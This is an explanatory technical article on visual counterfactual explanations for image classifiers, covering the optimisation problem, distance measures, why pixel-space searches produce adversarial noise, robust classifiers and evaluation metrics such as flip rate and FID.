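# Visual Counterfactual Explanations for Image Classifiers: The Optimisation Problem and the Limits of Early Generative Models

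## What a visual counterfactual explanation is and what it is for

A visual counterfactual explanation is a copy of an image, edited so that a classifier assigns it to a different class. The copy must still look like a real image and stay close to the original. Suppose a classifier that detects smiles labels a photograph of a woman "not smiling", and a user asks what would have to change for the label to be "smiling". The answer is an edited version of the photograph. It might show the same woman in the same light with the corners of her mouth raised. If the edit instead only adds lipstick, the user learns that the classifier responds to something other than smiles. The unedited photograph is called the original image, "smiling" is the target class, and the edited photograph is the counterfactual.

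The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, which colours each region by how much it contributed to the decision. For the woman's photograph, the map would probably highlight the area around the mouth, but it would not show whether widening, opening or reddening the mouth would change the label, because all three changes affect the same area. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two seabirds. A heat map for a Crested Auklet may highlight its crown, slender neck and coloured beak, but the Red Faced Cormorant shares many of these regions, so the map does not explain why the classifier chose one species over the other. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions changes with no clear location, such as shifts in colour or overall image quality,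 which a counterfactual can display and a heat map may miss.

Developers mostly use these explanations to look for faults in a classifier. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) describes a smile classifier that is confused by sunglasses. A heat map would highlight the sunglasses, while a counterfactual would show the same face without them, correctly classified. The most important faults are spurious correlations, which are links in the training data, such as one between gender and smiling, that a classifier may exploit even though they are irrelevant to the task. A developer who finds one can add corrected counterfactuals to the training data.

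### From loan decisions to images

The idea came from law and data protection. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to give people turned down by an automated system a useful explanation. Their example is a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This helps the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or act differently next time, without the lender having to reveal the model's inner workings. They took the notion of a closest possible world from philosophy, so the best counterfactual is the one that changes as little as possible while still producing the other outcome.

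They also trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But they pointed out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Likewise, one edited photograph without lipstick does not rule out that the smile classifier relies on lipstick.

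Even for that small table, the search at first returned invalid values. Race could only be 0 or 1, but the results included 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. This was easily fixed by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and keeping the closer result.

A loan form has a few fields, each with a meaning and a sensible range, but a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Telling someone that one pixel should be redder therefore explains little. Keeping every number within its range does not ensure a realistic image either, since nearly every array of legal pixel values looks like static. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all arrays, called the data manifold, and no one can write down its boundary. Wachter and colleagues noted that barely visible pixel changes can change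 an image classifier's prediction (researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples), and they wanted further research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for natural images. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2024 survey by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, draws the same contrast between tables and images and presents generative models, which learn from examples what realistic images look like, as the promising solution.

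### Five demands

The first requirement is validity, which means that the edit must change the classifier's decision. If slightly lifting a lip raises the probability of "smiling" from 10 to 40 per cent, the label stays the same, so the edit does not yet count as an explanation.

A valid edit can still be useless. A photograph of a different woman laughing would get the right label, but everything in it differs from the original. A useful edit should also be proximal, meaning that the edited image stays close to the original, and sparse, meaning that few meaningful attributes change. For example, a sparse edit would change the woman's mouth without adding a hat or a new hairstyle. Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish the two properties using the example of rotating an image by ninety degrees. This changes a single attribute, so it is sparse, but the result looks nothing like the original,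 so it is not proximal.

A realistic counterfactual shows a mouth with lips and teeth, even if a smear of pixels would be enough to change the classifier's prediction. When there are several counterfactuals for one image, they should also be diverse, meaning that they change different attributes. For example, one might raise the corners of the mouth, another add lipstick, and a third alter the hair. Three counterfactuals that differed only in the shade of lipstick would count as a single explanation.

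No edit can fully satisfy all of these, because they conflict. The closest valid image lies right where the classifier switches, so its expression may be too faint for a person to read. Bender and colleagues consider a face that is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change to that face may be a faint scatter of unrelated pixels, but a viewer would understand far more from a bold change to the mouth alone, so they prefer sparsity to minimal distance. Sparsity also conflicts with realism, because a natural smile lifts the cheeks and often parts the lips, and a face looks wrong if only the mouth changes.

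Once a search has found the nearest counterfactual, every other one is at least as far from the original image, so seeking variety generally means giving up some proximity. Wachter and colleagues accepted this trade-off and thought several diverse counterfactuals were often more informative than the single closest one. Kirilenko and colleagues agree that variety matters but warn that too many alternatives can overwhelm a user or suggest contradictory interpretations of the same decision. The right balance depends on the user. A developer looking for hidden biases should give up some proximity for variety, particularly because a search that returns one counterfactual may return only a trivial one, such as an added smile for a smile classifier. Someone who wants a single decision explained needs fewer alternatives.

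### What a counterfactual is evidence of

The word "fidelity" has two meanings in this field. Image fidelity is how realistic the edited image is and how well it keeps the detail and identity of the original. Explanation fidelity is how accurately the edit shows what the classifier relies on. Bender and colleagues stress this distinction because a photo editor needs only image fidelity. They argue that if a classifier relies on the background, a crude counterfactual that reveals this flaw is more useful than a polished one that hides it.

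That ranking seems right, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Poor image fidelity also damages the explanation. If an editing method blurs the whole face while adding a smile, a viewer cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the smile or to the blur.

A counterfactual also describes the classifier, not the world in the photograph. If an edit makes a man's face more feminine and the label flips to "smiling", this does not show that women smile more or that gender causes smiling. Wachter and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of real causes. Parafita and Vitrià (2019) raise a more serious objection in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*. In the theory of causation, a counterfactual starts from an intervention, which fixes one factor, such as a beard, and lets everything that depends on it change before the classifier is tested. Searching for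 a different label first and then asking which factors changed reverses this order. Some factors may have changed only because they make the decisive one more likely, so the user may blame the wrong factor.

The objection limits what a user may conclude. If lipstick and a softer jaw appear together and the label flips, the classifier responded to the pair, and the user needs a further test to find out which of them changed the label. But for the causal alternative, Parafita and Vitrià assume that the relevant factors are known for every training image, along with a graph of which factor causes which. Most collections of photographs have no such graph.

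### Swapping regions between two real images

One early method needed no generative model. Goyal and colleagues take the original image and a second real image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, then look for the fewest regions of the first that they must replace with regions of the second to change the classifier's decision. They replace the classifier's internal features rather than pixels. The convolutional layers of their bird classifier turn each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding 512 numbers that describe the visual features of one area, and the final layers use this grid to decide on a species. The method copies one cell from the second grid into one cell of the first, runs the remaining layers, and records the probability of the target class. It tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that gives the highest probability, and repeats until the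 label changes. On photographs of 200 bird species, this took 7.4 swaps on average for a randomly chosen target species and 5.3 for a similar one.

The method copies features from real photographs, so it does not have to generate beaks or wings, but it also does not produce a finished picture. Goyal and colleagues pasted the chosen regions together for illustration, and the composites looked poor when the two birds had different poses. In one, the second bird's long legs replaced the first bird's head.

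Goyal and colleagues also tested whether such explanations teach people anything, which few papers in this field do. Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning learned to tell pairs of bird species apart, with nine training and five test images per session. After a wrong answer during training, they saw either the regions that distinguished the two species or a heat map from GradCAM, a common method, or were told only that the answer was wrong, depending on the condition. Test accuracy was 78.77 per cent with counterfactual regions, 74.29 with heat maps and 71.09 with no explanation. In the abstract, the researchers report that users do better with counterfactuals, but in the body of the paper they give a confidence level of only 87 per cent for the advantage over no explanation and 51 per cent for the advantage over heat maps. The second figure is no evidence that counterfactuals beat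 heat maps, and they call for further study.

### Gradients and three kinds of generator

Methods that draw a new image need a way to steer it towards the target class. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $s$. For a yes-or-no question, the function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts $s$ into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 50 per cent and a logit of 2 gives about 88 per cent. The gradient of the logit lists, for every input number, how fast the logit would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, while a counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image or the input of a second network that draws it.

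That second network is the generator. Many generators produce an image from a latent code, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the list of pixels. The space of all such codes is called the latent space.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a bell-shaped range of likely codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code sampled from that range. Training balances two penalties, one for differences between the rebuilt image and the original, and one for codes that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The second penalty keeps the space of codes, called the latent space, orderly enough to search. To edit a photograph, a method encodes it, shifts the code and decodes the result.

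In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) train two networks against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The generator improves by making the discriminator err. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce sharp pictures, but their training is unstable, and they are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator covers only a narrow part of the variety in the data. A basic GAN also has no encoder, so editing a given photograph first requires finding a code that reproduces it.

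A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho et al., 2020) sets out the common version. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to give $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ grows, and the network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. The model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. An editing method can instead start from a partly noised copy of the original and use the classifier's gradient to guide the denoising. In this basic form, the noisy image has as many pixels as the original, so the model does not compress the image into a short code.

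### The CelebA faces

Most of the evidence on visual counterfactuals comes from one photograph dataset, CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) presented in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. According to MMLAB's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with each image labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "Smiling", "Male", "Young" and "Eyeglasses". The dataset is popular because of these labels. A researcher can train a smile classifier on one attribute and use the other 39 to check what else a counterfactual changed, usually with an oracle, a separate network trained to recognise all 40.

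The labels can also affect the results. "Smiling", "High Cheekbones" and "Mouth Slightly Open" are separate attributes, so a natural smile can register as three changes and look less sparse than it is. Some attributes, such as "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup", often occur together, which gives a classifier real correlations to exploit. Others, such as "Oval Face", are vague. The network that Liu and colleagues built reached 99 per cent accuracy on eyeglasses and 92 per cent on smiling but only 66 per cent on "Oval Face", and an oracle with similar weaknesses would miscount changes to the shape of a face. The pictures also show celebrities, mostly photographed by professionals, so a method that edits them well has not been shown to work on ordinary phone snapshots, let alone medical scans.

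## The optimisation problem, and why searching over pixels fails

To search for a counterfactual, a computer needs the five demands as quantities it can calculate. Let $x$ be the original image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $x'$ be a candidate edit, $k$ the target class and $f(x')$ the label that the classifier gives the edit. Bender and colleagues write the search as a constrained problem, which in this notation is

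$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=k \quad \text{and} \quad x'\in\mathcal{M}.$$

The distance $d(x,x')$ measures how much the edit changed, so minimising it keeps the result proximal. The condition $f(x')=k$ requires validity, and the last condition requires realism, since $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold. For the unsmiling woman, the solution is the realistic image nearest to her photograph among those the classifier labels "smiling". The formulation can favour sparsity only through the choice of distance, and it does not include diversity because its solution is a single image.

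Gradient methods cannot work with $f(x')=k$ as it stands. The label stays constant until the edit crosses the classifier's boundary and then jumps, so it gives no hint of which way to move. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, faced the same obstacle when they built attacks on classifiers, and they replaced the condition with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the target class gains ground. Wachter and colleagues do the same for explanations. The result is the penalty form:

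$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\ell(x',k) + d(x,x').$$

The classification loss $\ell(x',k)$ is high when the classifier gives the target class a low score. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a fall in that loss counts against extra distance from the original image. With $\lambda=0$, only distance counts, so the optimum is the unedited image. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time until the output is close enough to the target.

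Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest weight that flips the label, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, weights below 0.1 rarely changed the label, while weights above 1 always did but altered the image more than necessary. Some papers put the weight on the distance instead, in which case it has to be lowered to flip the label. The search must be repeated for each image. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) say there is no principled way to choose such a weight, and they could not find a setting of an earlier editing method that worked across images and classifiers.

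Another version fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ for the distance and maximises the target probability within it. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, prefer this version because a budget has a plain meaning, unlike a weight on the distance. The solution is the image with the highest target probability within the budget, rather than the nearest image with the new label. If the budget is too small, the label may not change.

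The penalty and budget versions both omit $\mathcal{M}$. In its place, they usually require only that every pixel value lie between 0 and 1.

### Choosing a distance

The common distances belong to one family:

$$d_p(x,x')=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. With $p=2$ it is the L2 or Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing a single pixel by 1 gives a distance of 1 under either measure. Changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each still gives an L1 distance of 1, but an L2 distance of only 0.1. A search that minimises L2 therefore tends to spread small changes across the whole image, while one that minimises L1 gains nothing by spreading them and concentrates the edit on the few inputs that affect the classifier most.

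Wachter and colleagues found this pattern in their law school data. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance score of 39. With a squared Euclidean distance, scaled to the spread of each field, the counterfactual lowered both, to 3.0 and 34. With a scaled L1 distance, it lowered only the entrance score, to 34, a change that is easier to describe.

For photographs, neither distance matches what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes thousands of pixel values but is barely visible. Perceptual distances, such as the widely used LPIPS, are meant to correct this by comparing the two images' internal features in a trained network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) warned in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* against trusting such features too far, since two images that nobody can tell apart may correspond to entirely different classes in a network's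 representation. Because a perceptual distance is also computed by a neural network, a search may exploit that network's blind spots as well as the classifier's.

### Why the search returns noise

A linear classifier shows what happens without $\mathcal{M}$. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the woman's photograph has a logit of −2 for "smiling", a probability of about 12 per cent. Raising the probability to 88 per cent requires a logit of +2, so the edit has to raise the logit by 4.

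The cheapest way is to raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, all by the same small amount $\eta$. Each input then adds $0.01\eta$ to the logit:

$$49{,}152 \times 0.01 \times \eta = 4, \qquad \eta \approx 0.008.$$

Computers usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. A step of 0.008 is about 2 levels, which is too small to see. The classifier's output has changed from a fairly high probability that the woman is not smiling to a fairly high probability that she is, although her mouth looks the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general formula for this kind of edit. Moving every input by twice the size of the logit, divided by the sum of the absolute weights, reverses the logit's sign and keeps its size. Here that is 4 divided by 491.5, the same 0.008.

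The direction of the edit matters far more than its strength. If each input moved by 0.008 up or down at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the logit would typically shift by about 0.02, which is why camera noise at this level is harmless. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so a search that follows the gradient makes all 49,152 small contributions shift the logit in the same direction.

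Minimising distance makes this outcome more likely. The noise has an L2 length of about 1.8. An edit that redraws a mouth 30 pixels wide and 12 high, changing 1,080 numbers by 0.3 each, has an L2 length of about 9.9. Even if both edits flipped the label, the search would return the noise. Minimising L1 distance instead does not solve the problem. It can concentrate the change in fewer values, but the logit still has to move by 4, and each input can move it by at most 0.01. At least 400 values would therefore have to swing from one end of their range to the other, which would add coloured specks to the woman's photograph but not a smile.

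Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form and tested it on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits to 99 per cent after they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction for the classifier, although people could still read the digits. The added pattern did not resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, but the same one-step method fooled GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

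It is less certain how far the linear argument explains deep networks. For 1,000 test images in each of two datasets, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from the image to its adversarial version and found that the target logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the original and altered images lie in different linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption that one piece covers both. It also reports that the network bends more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These findings can both hold, because a path with many small bends may still be nearly straight. The worked example shows that a large number of inputs is enough to produce invisible flips, but it does not rule out other causes.

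### How much counterfactual and adversarial methods overlap

Wachter and colleagues had already remarked that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change of label, computes a counterfactual under another name. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the resemblance is. They assume that near the original input the logit is linear, $w^\top x+b$, and their derivations use the squared L2 distance. They apply the squared loss of Wachter and colleagues to the logit. If the logit has to change by $m$, the penalty form then has an exact solution:

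$$x'-x = \frac{\lambda m}{1+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack also move the input along $w$, so under these assumptions the three methods differ only in how far they move it. As $\lambda$ grows, the length of the counterfactual step approaches $m/\lVert w\rVert$, which is the length of DeepFool's step if the target is a logit of 0, exactly on the boundary. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the difference between the solutions. These bounds are tighter when the original input's score is already close to the target.

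The formula also shows why the weight $\lambda$ has to rise. In the photograph example, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is about 4.9 and $m$ is 4. With $\lambda=0.1$ the logit rises only from −2 to about −0.7, so the label stays "not smiling". The label flips once $\lambda$ passes about 0.2, and with $\lambda=10$ the logit reaches 1.9. Raising $\lambda$ makes the edit stronger but doesn't change its pattern, which remains invisible at every weight.

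Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared two methods that use a generator, one from research on explanations and the other from research on attacks. Both look for the smallest change to a latent code that flips the label. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generator and encoder and every feature is allowed to change.

The experiments used three tables of personal data: the Adult census data (48,842 people, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting release on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). The classifiers were logistic regression and a small neural network. For each person, the researchers ranked the features by how much each method had changed them and correlated the rankings. With the neural network, Wachter's method correlated with the two gradient attacks at 0.92 to 0.97 on Adult and COMPAS, and the two generator-based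 methods correlated with each other at 0.98 and 1.00. Correlations between the two families were lower, at 0.63 to 0.74. The generator-based methods shared the same autoencoder, which helps explain their near-perfect match.

None of these experiments used images. In a table, an edit that raises someone's working hours is readable whichever algorithm produced it, so the overlap does little harm. With photographs, the similar mathematics means that a method intended to produce explanations may produce adversarial examples instead. The difference between the two depends on human judgement. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define an adversarial example as a change that alters the classifier's decision although the image still clearly belongs to its original class. The penalty form has no term for that judgement,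 and in the constrained form only $\mathcal{M}$ could exclude adversarial noise.

### What makes the search difficult

Putting $\mathcal{M}$ back is hard because it has no formula. Later methods substitute a generator for the missing formula and search its latent space.

The problem is also non-convex. In a convex problem, walking downhill always leads to the lowest point, but a deep classifier produces a landscape with many hollows, and a search may settle in one that is far from the best. Wachter and colleagues start several searches from different random values and keep the best result, though they note that the other hollows can supply a diverse set of counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues allow five random restarts of 75 steps each. Neither procedure guarantees the nearest counterfactual, so "minimal" in a paper usually means the smallest change that its search found.

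Depending on the loss, the landscape can be flat where the search begins. Let $p$ be the probability of "smiling". A squared loss on the probability, $(1-p)^2$, changes with the logit at the rate $-2p(1-p)^2$. If the classifier is confident that the woman is not smiling, $p$ is close to 0, where the function that turns logits into probabilities is saturated, so this rate is also close to 0. Cross-entropy towards the target, $-\log p$, changes at the rate $-(1-p)$, which is close to −1 in the same situation. The table gives the size of each rate.

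| Logit for "smiling" | Probability | Squared loss on the probability | Cross-entropy towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00009 | 1.00 |

The squared loss therefore gives almost no gradient on the images the classifier is most confident about, while cross-entropy towards the target gives its largest gradient on them. A search that increases the cross-entropy of the current label instead, $-\log(1-p)$, has a rate of $p$, so it stalls on these images as the squared loss does. Both losses in the table flatten out as $p$ approaches 1, but by then the label has flipped. A squared loss on the logit, as in the analysis by Pawelczyk and colleagues, does not saturate.

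Carlini and Wagner measured how much saturation hinders the search on MNIST by comparing seven losses, each with several methods of keeping pixels in range. With their preferred method, three losses built directly on probabilities succeeded in only 44 to 55 per cent of attempts in the average case and 17 to 24 per cent in the worst. Cross-entropy and a loss that compares logits succeeded every time, although cross-entropy needed larger changes, with an average L2 distance of 4.35 against 3.47. A large weight on the loss can get a saturated search moving, and for one of the probability losses the average weight was about a million. But once the edit leaves the flat region and the gradient recovers, a weight that large swamps the distance term and the search overshoots.

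Even restricting pixels to the range 0 to 1 can make the gradient zero. If a program lets a value rise above 1 but treats it as 1 when computing the loss, small changes to that value don't affect the loss. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh u+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every $u$, and searching over $u$.

A good loss cannot correct for poor gradients within the classifier. The gradient for each pixel is the rate in the table multiplied by that pixel's effect on the logit. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues observe that in ordinary classifiers these effects are noisy and have little to do with anything a person would recognise.

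Even a perfect description of $\mathcal{M}$ would not solve the problem. Bender and colleagues argue that classifiers have small irregularities among realistic images too. Suppose a slight change in the light on the woman's cheek flips the label for this photograph but does not affect the labels of other faces. The edited photograph is valid, realistic and very close to the original, but it misleads a developer who wants to know what the classifier generally uses. A search for the nearest flip is particularly likely to find such quirks, because it stops at the first place where the boundary comes close. Bender and colleagues therefore smooth the classifier before they search.

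### Training the classifier to resist noise

One remedy leaves the search over pixels alone and changes the classifier. Adversarial training shows the classifier the worst small change to each training image and teaches it to keep the correct label. For network weights $\theta$, training images $x$ and correct labels $y$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,y).$$

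The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear classifier, an attack that moves every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ cuts the margin of the correct answer by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For the classifier with 49,152 weights of ±0.01, an attack of two grey levels lowers the logit by almost 3.9. Training against such attacks penalises reliance on thousands of faint cues, so the classifier has to use fewer and stronger ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network this way, its error rate on their attacks fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

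Robustness helps with counterfactuals because a small invisible pattern no longer flips the label, so the gradient has to lead to larger changes, which often look like the target class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein searched within a fixed L2 distance of the original image, using several image collections. With an ordinary classifier, the target probability rose sharply, but only fine-grained noise appeared. With robust classifiers, features of the target class emerged. They used no generator so that the changes would come from the classifier alone. Their own training method also shows the classifier unrelated images and penalises confidence anywhere near them, so high confidence tends to appear only after the image has gained recognisable features.

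Once the noise is gone, the choice of distance visibly affects the edits. Boreiko and colleagues worked with a robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. L2 edits changed the background as well as the object, while L1 edits gave single pixels unnatural, extreme colours, so they chose $p=1.5$ as a compromise. The usual algorithm moves any edit that exceeds the budget back to the nearest permitted image, but there is no efficient way to do this for $p=1.5$, so they used the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, it finds the permitted image furthest along the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it, which keeps the edit within the permitted set.

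They then showed 18 machine-learning researchers edits of 94 images. Participants judged 38.2 per cent of the L1.5 edits realistic, compared with 33.8 per cent for L2 and 23.5 per cent for L1. The advantage of L1.5 over L2 is statistically significant but small, and most of the L1.5 edits still did not look real to participants. Participants found the changes subtle but understandable in 49.1 per cent of L1.5 edits, 41.5 per cent of L2 edits and 34.7 per cent of L1 edits. L1.5 and L2 did about equally well at introducing meaningful features of the target class, at 63.1 and 64.0 per cent.

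The edits were still good enough to expose a fault in the classifier. Counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith" showed that it associated the apple with watermarks, a spurious correlation that Boreiko and colleagues traced to the training photographs. They report the same association in other ImageNet classifiers.

Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Augustin, Meinke and Hein measured 96.2 per cent accuracy for the ordinary classifier and 90.8 per cent after standard adversarial training. The gentler setting of their own method reached 93.5 per cent. On ImageNet in 2022, the robust classifier that Boreiko and colleagues used was right only 57.5 per cent of the time. Few organisations would replace a working classifier with a less accurate one just to get explanations.

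Developers who keep the ordinary classifier but explain a robust copy are explaining the wrong model. Adversarial training works by changing which features a network uses. The invisible pattern that flipped the ordinary classifier was useless to a human reader, but that classifier did respond to it, and the robust copy no longer does. A developer can feed the copy's counterfactuals to the ordinary classifier and see whether its label changes too, as with the watermark. This test catches faults that the two models share, but not a shortcut that only the ordinary model uses, because the copy's gradient never leads the search there. Explaining the ordinary model therefore means leaving its weights unchanged and restricting the images that the search may return.

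## Measuring validity, realism, closeness and variety

A generator can restrict the search to realistic images, but researchers still have to choose which generator to use and how to search it. To compare the options, they should decide before the first search which photographs to edit, towards which target class, how many attempts each photograph gets, and what score counts as a pass. Nearly every score in this field improves if researchers loosen one of these choices afterwards.

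An edit that explains nothing can also score well. A convenient way to check each test is to apply it to the invisible pattern that flipped the linear smile classifier. If the pattern passes a test, that test alone cannot distinguish explanations from adversarial examples.

### Validity

The flip rate is the share of attempts that reach the target class. For $N$ photographs, where $x'_i$ is the edit of photograph $i$ and $k_i$ its target class,

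$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=k_i].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the classifier gives the edit the target label and 0 otherwise. The invisible pattern scores 100 per cent.

The flip rate counts an edit as a success whether the classifier gives the target class a bare majority or near certainty. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) compared their method, DiME, with a variant that stops as soon as the label flips. The flip rates were almost equal, at 97.9 and 97.3 per cent, but in successful edits the classifier gave the target class an average probability of 92 per cent with the full method and only 65 per cent with the variant. The flip rate also depends on the number of attempts, since DiME tries up to three strengths of classifier guidance before it records a failure.

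Flip rates also vary between papers that test the same method. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) report at least 95 per cent for their next method, ACE, on faces and traffic scenes. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same pretrained networks but measured 77.5 per cent for ACE on smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA.

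Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, also check for adversarial examples by showing each edit to other classifiers and counting how often those assign the target class. This helps because noise tailored to one network often fails on another. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, similarly use a second classifier to compute a "non-adversarial" flip rate. On synthetic images in which the classifier classifies a square by its brightness, the rate was 1.2 per cent for ACE, 8.0 per cent for DiME and 92.1 per cent for SCE, the smoothed search that Bender and colleagues proposed in 2025.

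An edit that does not work on other classifiers should be examined but not automatically disqualified, because classifiers can rely on different evidence. If only one smile classifier relies on lipstick, adding lipstick will not change the others' predictions, but that edit is exactly what the developer needs to see. For the same reason, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), who explain deepfake detectors in *Counter-DECEIVR*, neither expect nor want an edit to work on a second detector.

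### Which photographs count

Many papers compute realism, closeness and variety only on successful edits, which favours a method that fails on difficult photographs. Suppose two methods each edit the same 100 faces, of which 50 are easy to flip and 50 are hard. If one method flips only the easy faces and the other flips all 100, only the second method's scores include the hard faces, so it can score worse despite succeeding more often.

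| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faces flipped | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hard faces flipped | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Attributes changed per easy face | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Attributes changed per hard face | none flipped | 5.0 |
| Average over all successes | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Successes that still look like the same person | 45 of 45 (100%) | 86 of 95 (91%) |

Method B flips the classifier's decision on more than twice as many faces as Method A and makes sparser edits to the easy ones, but A has better scores on both averages. Comparing the methods only on faces that both flip, and reporting each method's flip rate, would put B ahead.

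This happened with DiVE, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues. Their paper gave no flip rate, so Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed the smile edits in 2022 and found that only 44.6 per cent had flipped the label. A search of 100 steps raised this to 92.0 per cent, but the share of successful edits that kept the person's identity fell from 97.3 to 73.4 per cent. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the new search settings could also have changed the easy faces more.

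### Realism

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to evaluate GANs. It compares two sets of images. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of features, normally 2,048 of them. FID then summarises each set by its average features $\mu$ and by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together:

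$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term measures the gap between the averages, and the second measures the difference in spread ($\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). A lower score is better, and two identical sets score 0.

Small samples inflate FID. Suppose each of the 2,048 features has a variance of 1, and both sets contain $n$ images drawn independently from the same source. The true distance is 0, but the two means differ by chance, so the first term averages $2\times2{,}048/n$. That is 41 for 100 images, 4.1 for 1,000 and 0.41 for 10,000, before the second term adds its own error. The small sample therefore raises the FID of a method with few successes, even though easy photographs lower it. In one comparison, Jeanneret and colleagues drew the same number of successes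 for every method, repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results. This removes the advantage of a larger sample, but not that of easier faces. *CounterFlow* (2026), which computes FID from test images of a single class, warns that its values are higher than usual and that only comparisons within its own protocol are meaningful.

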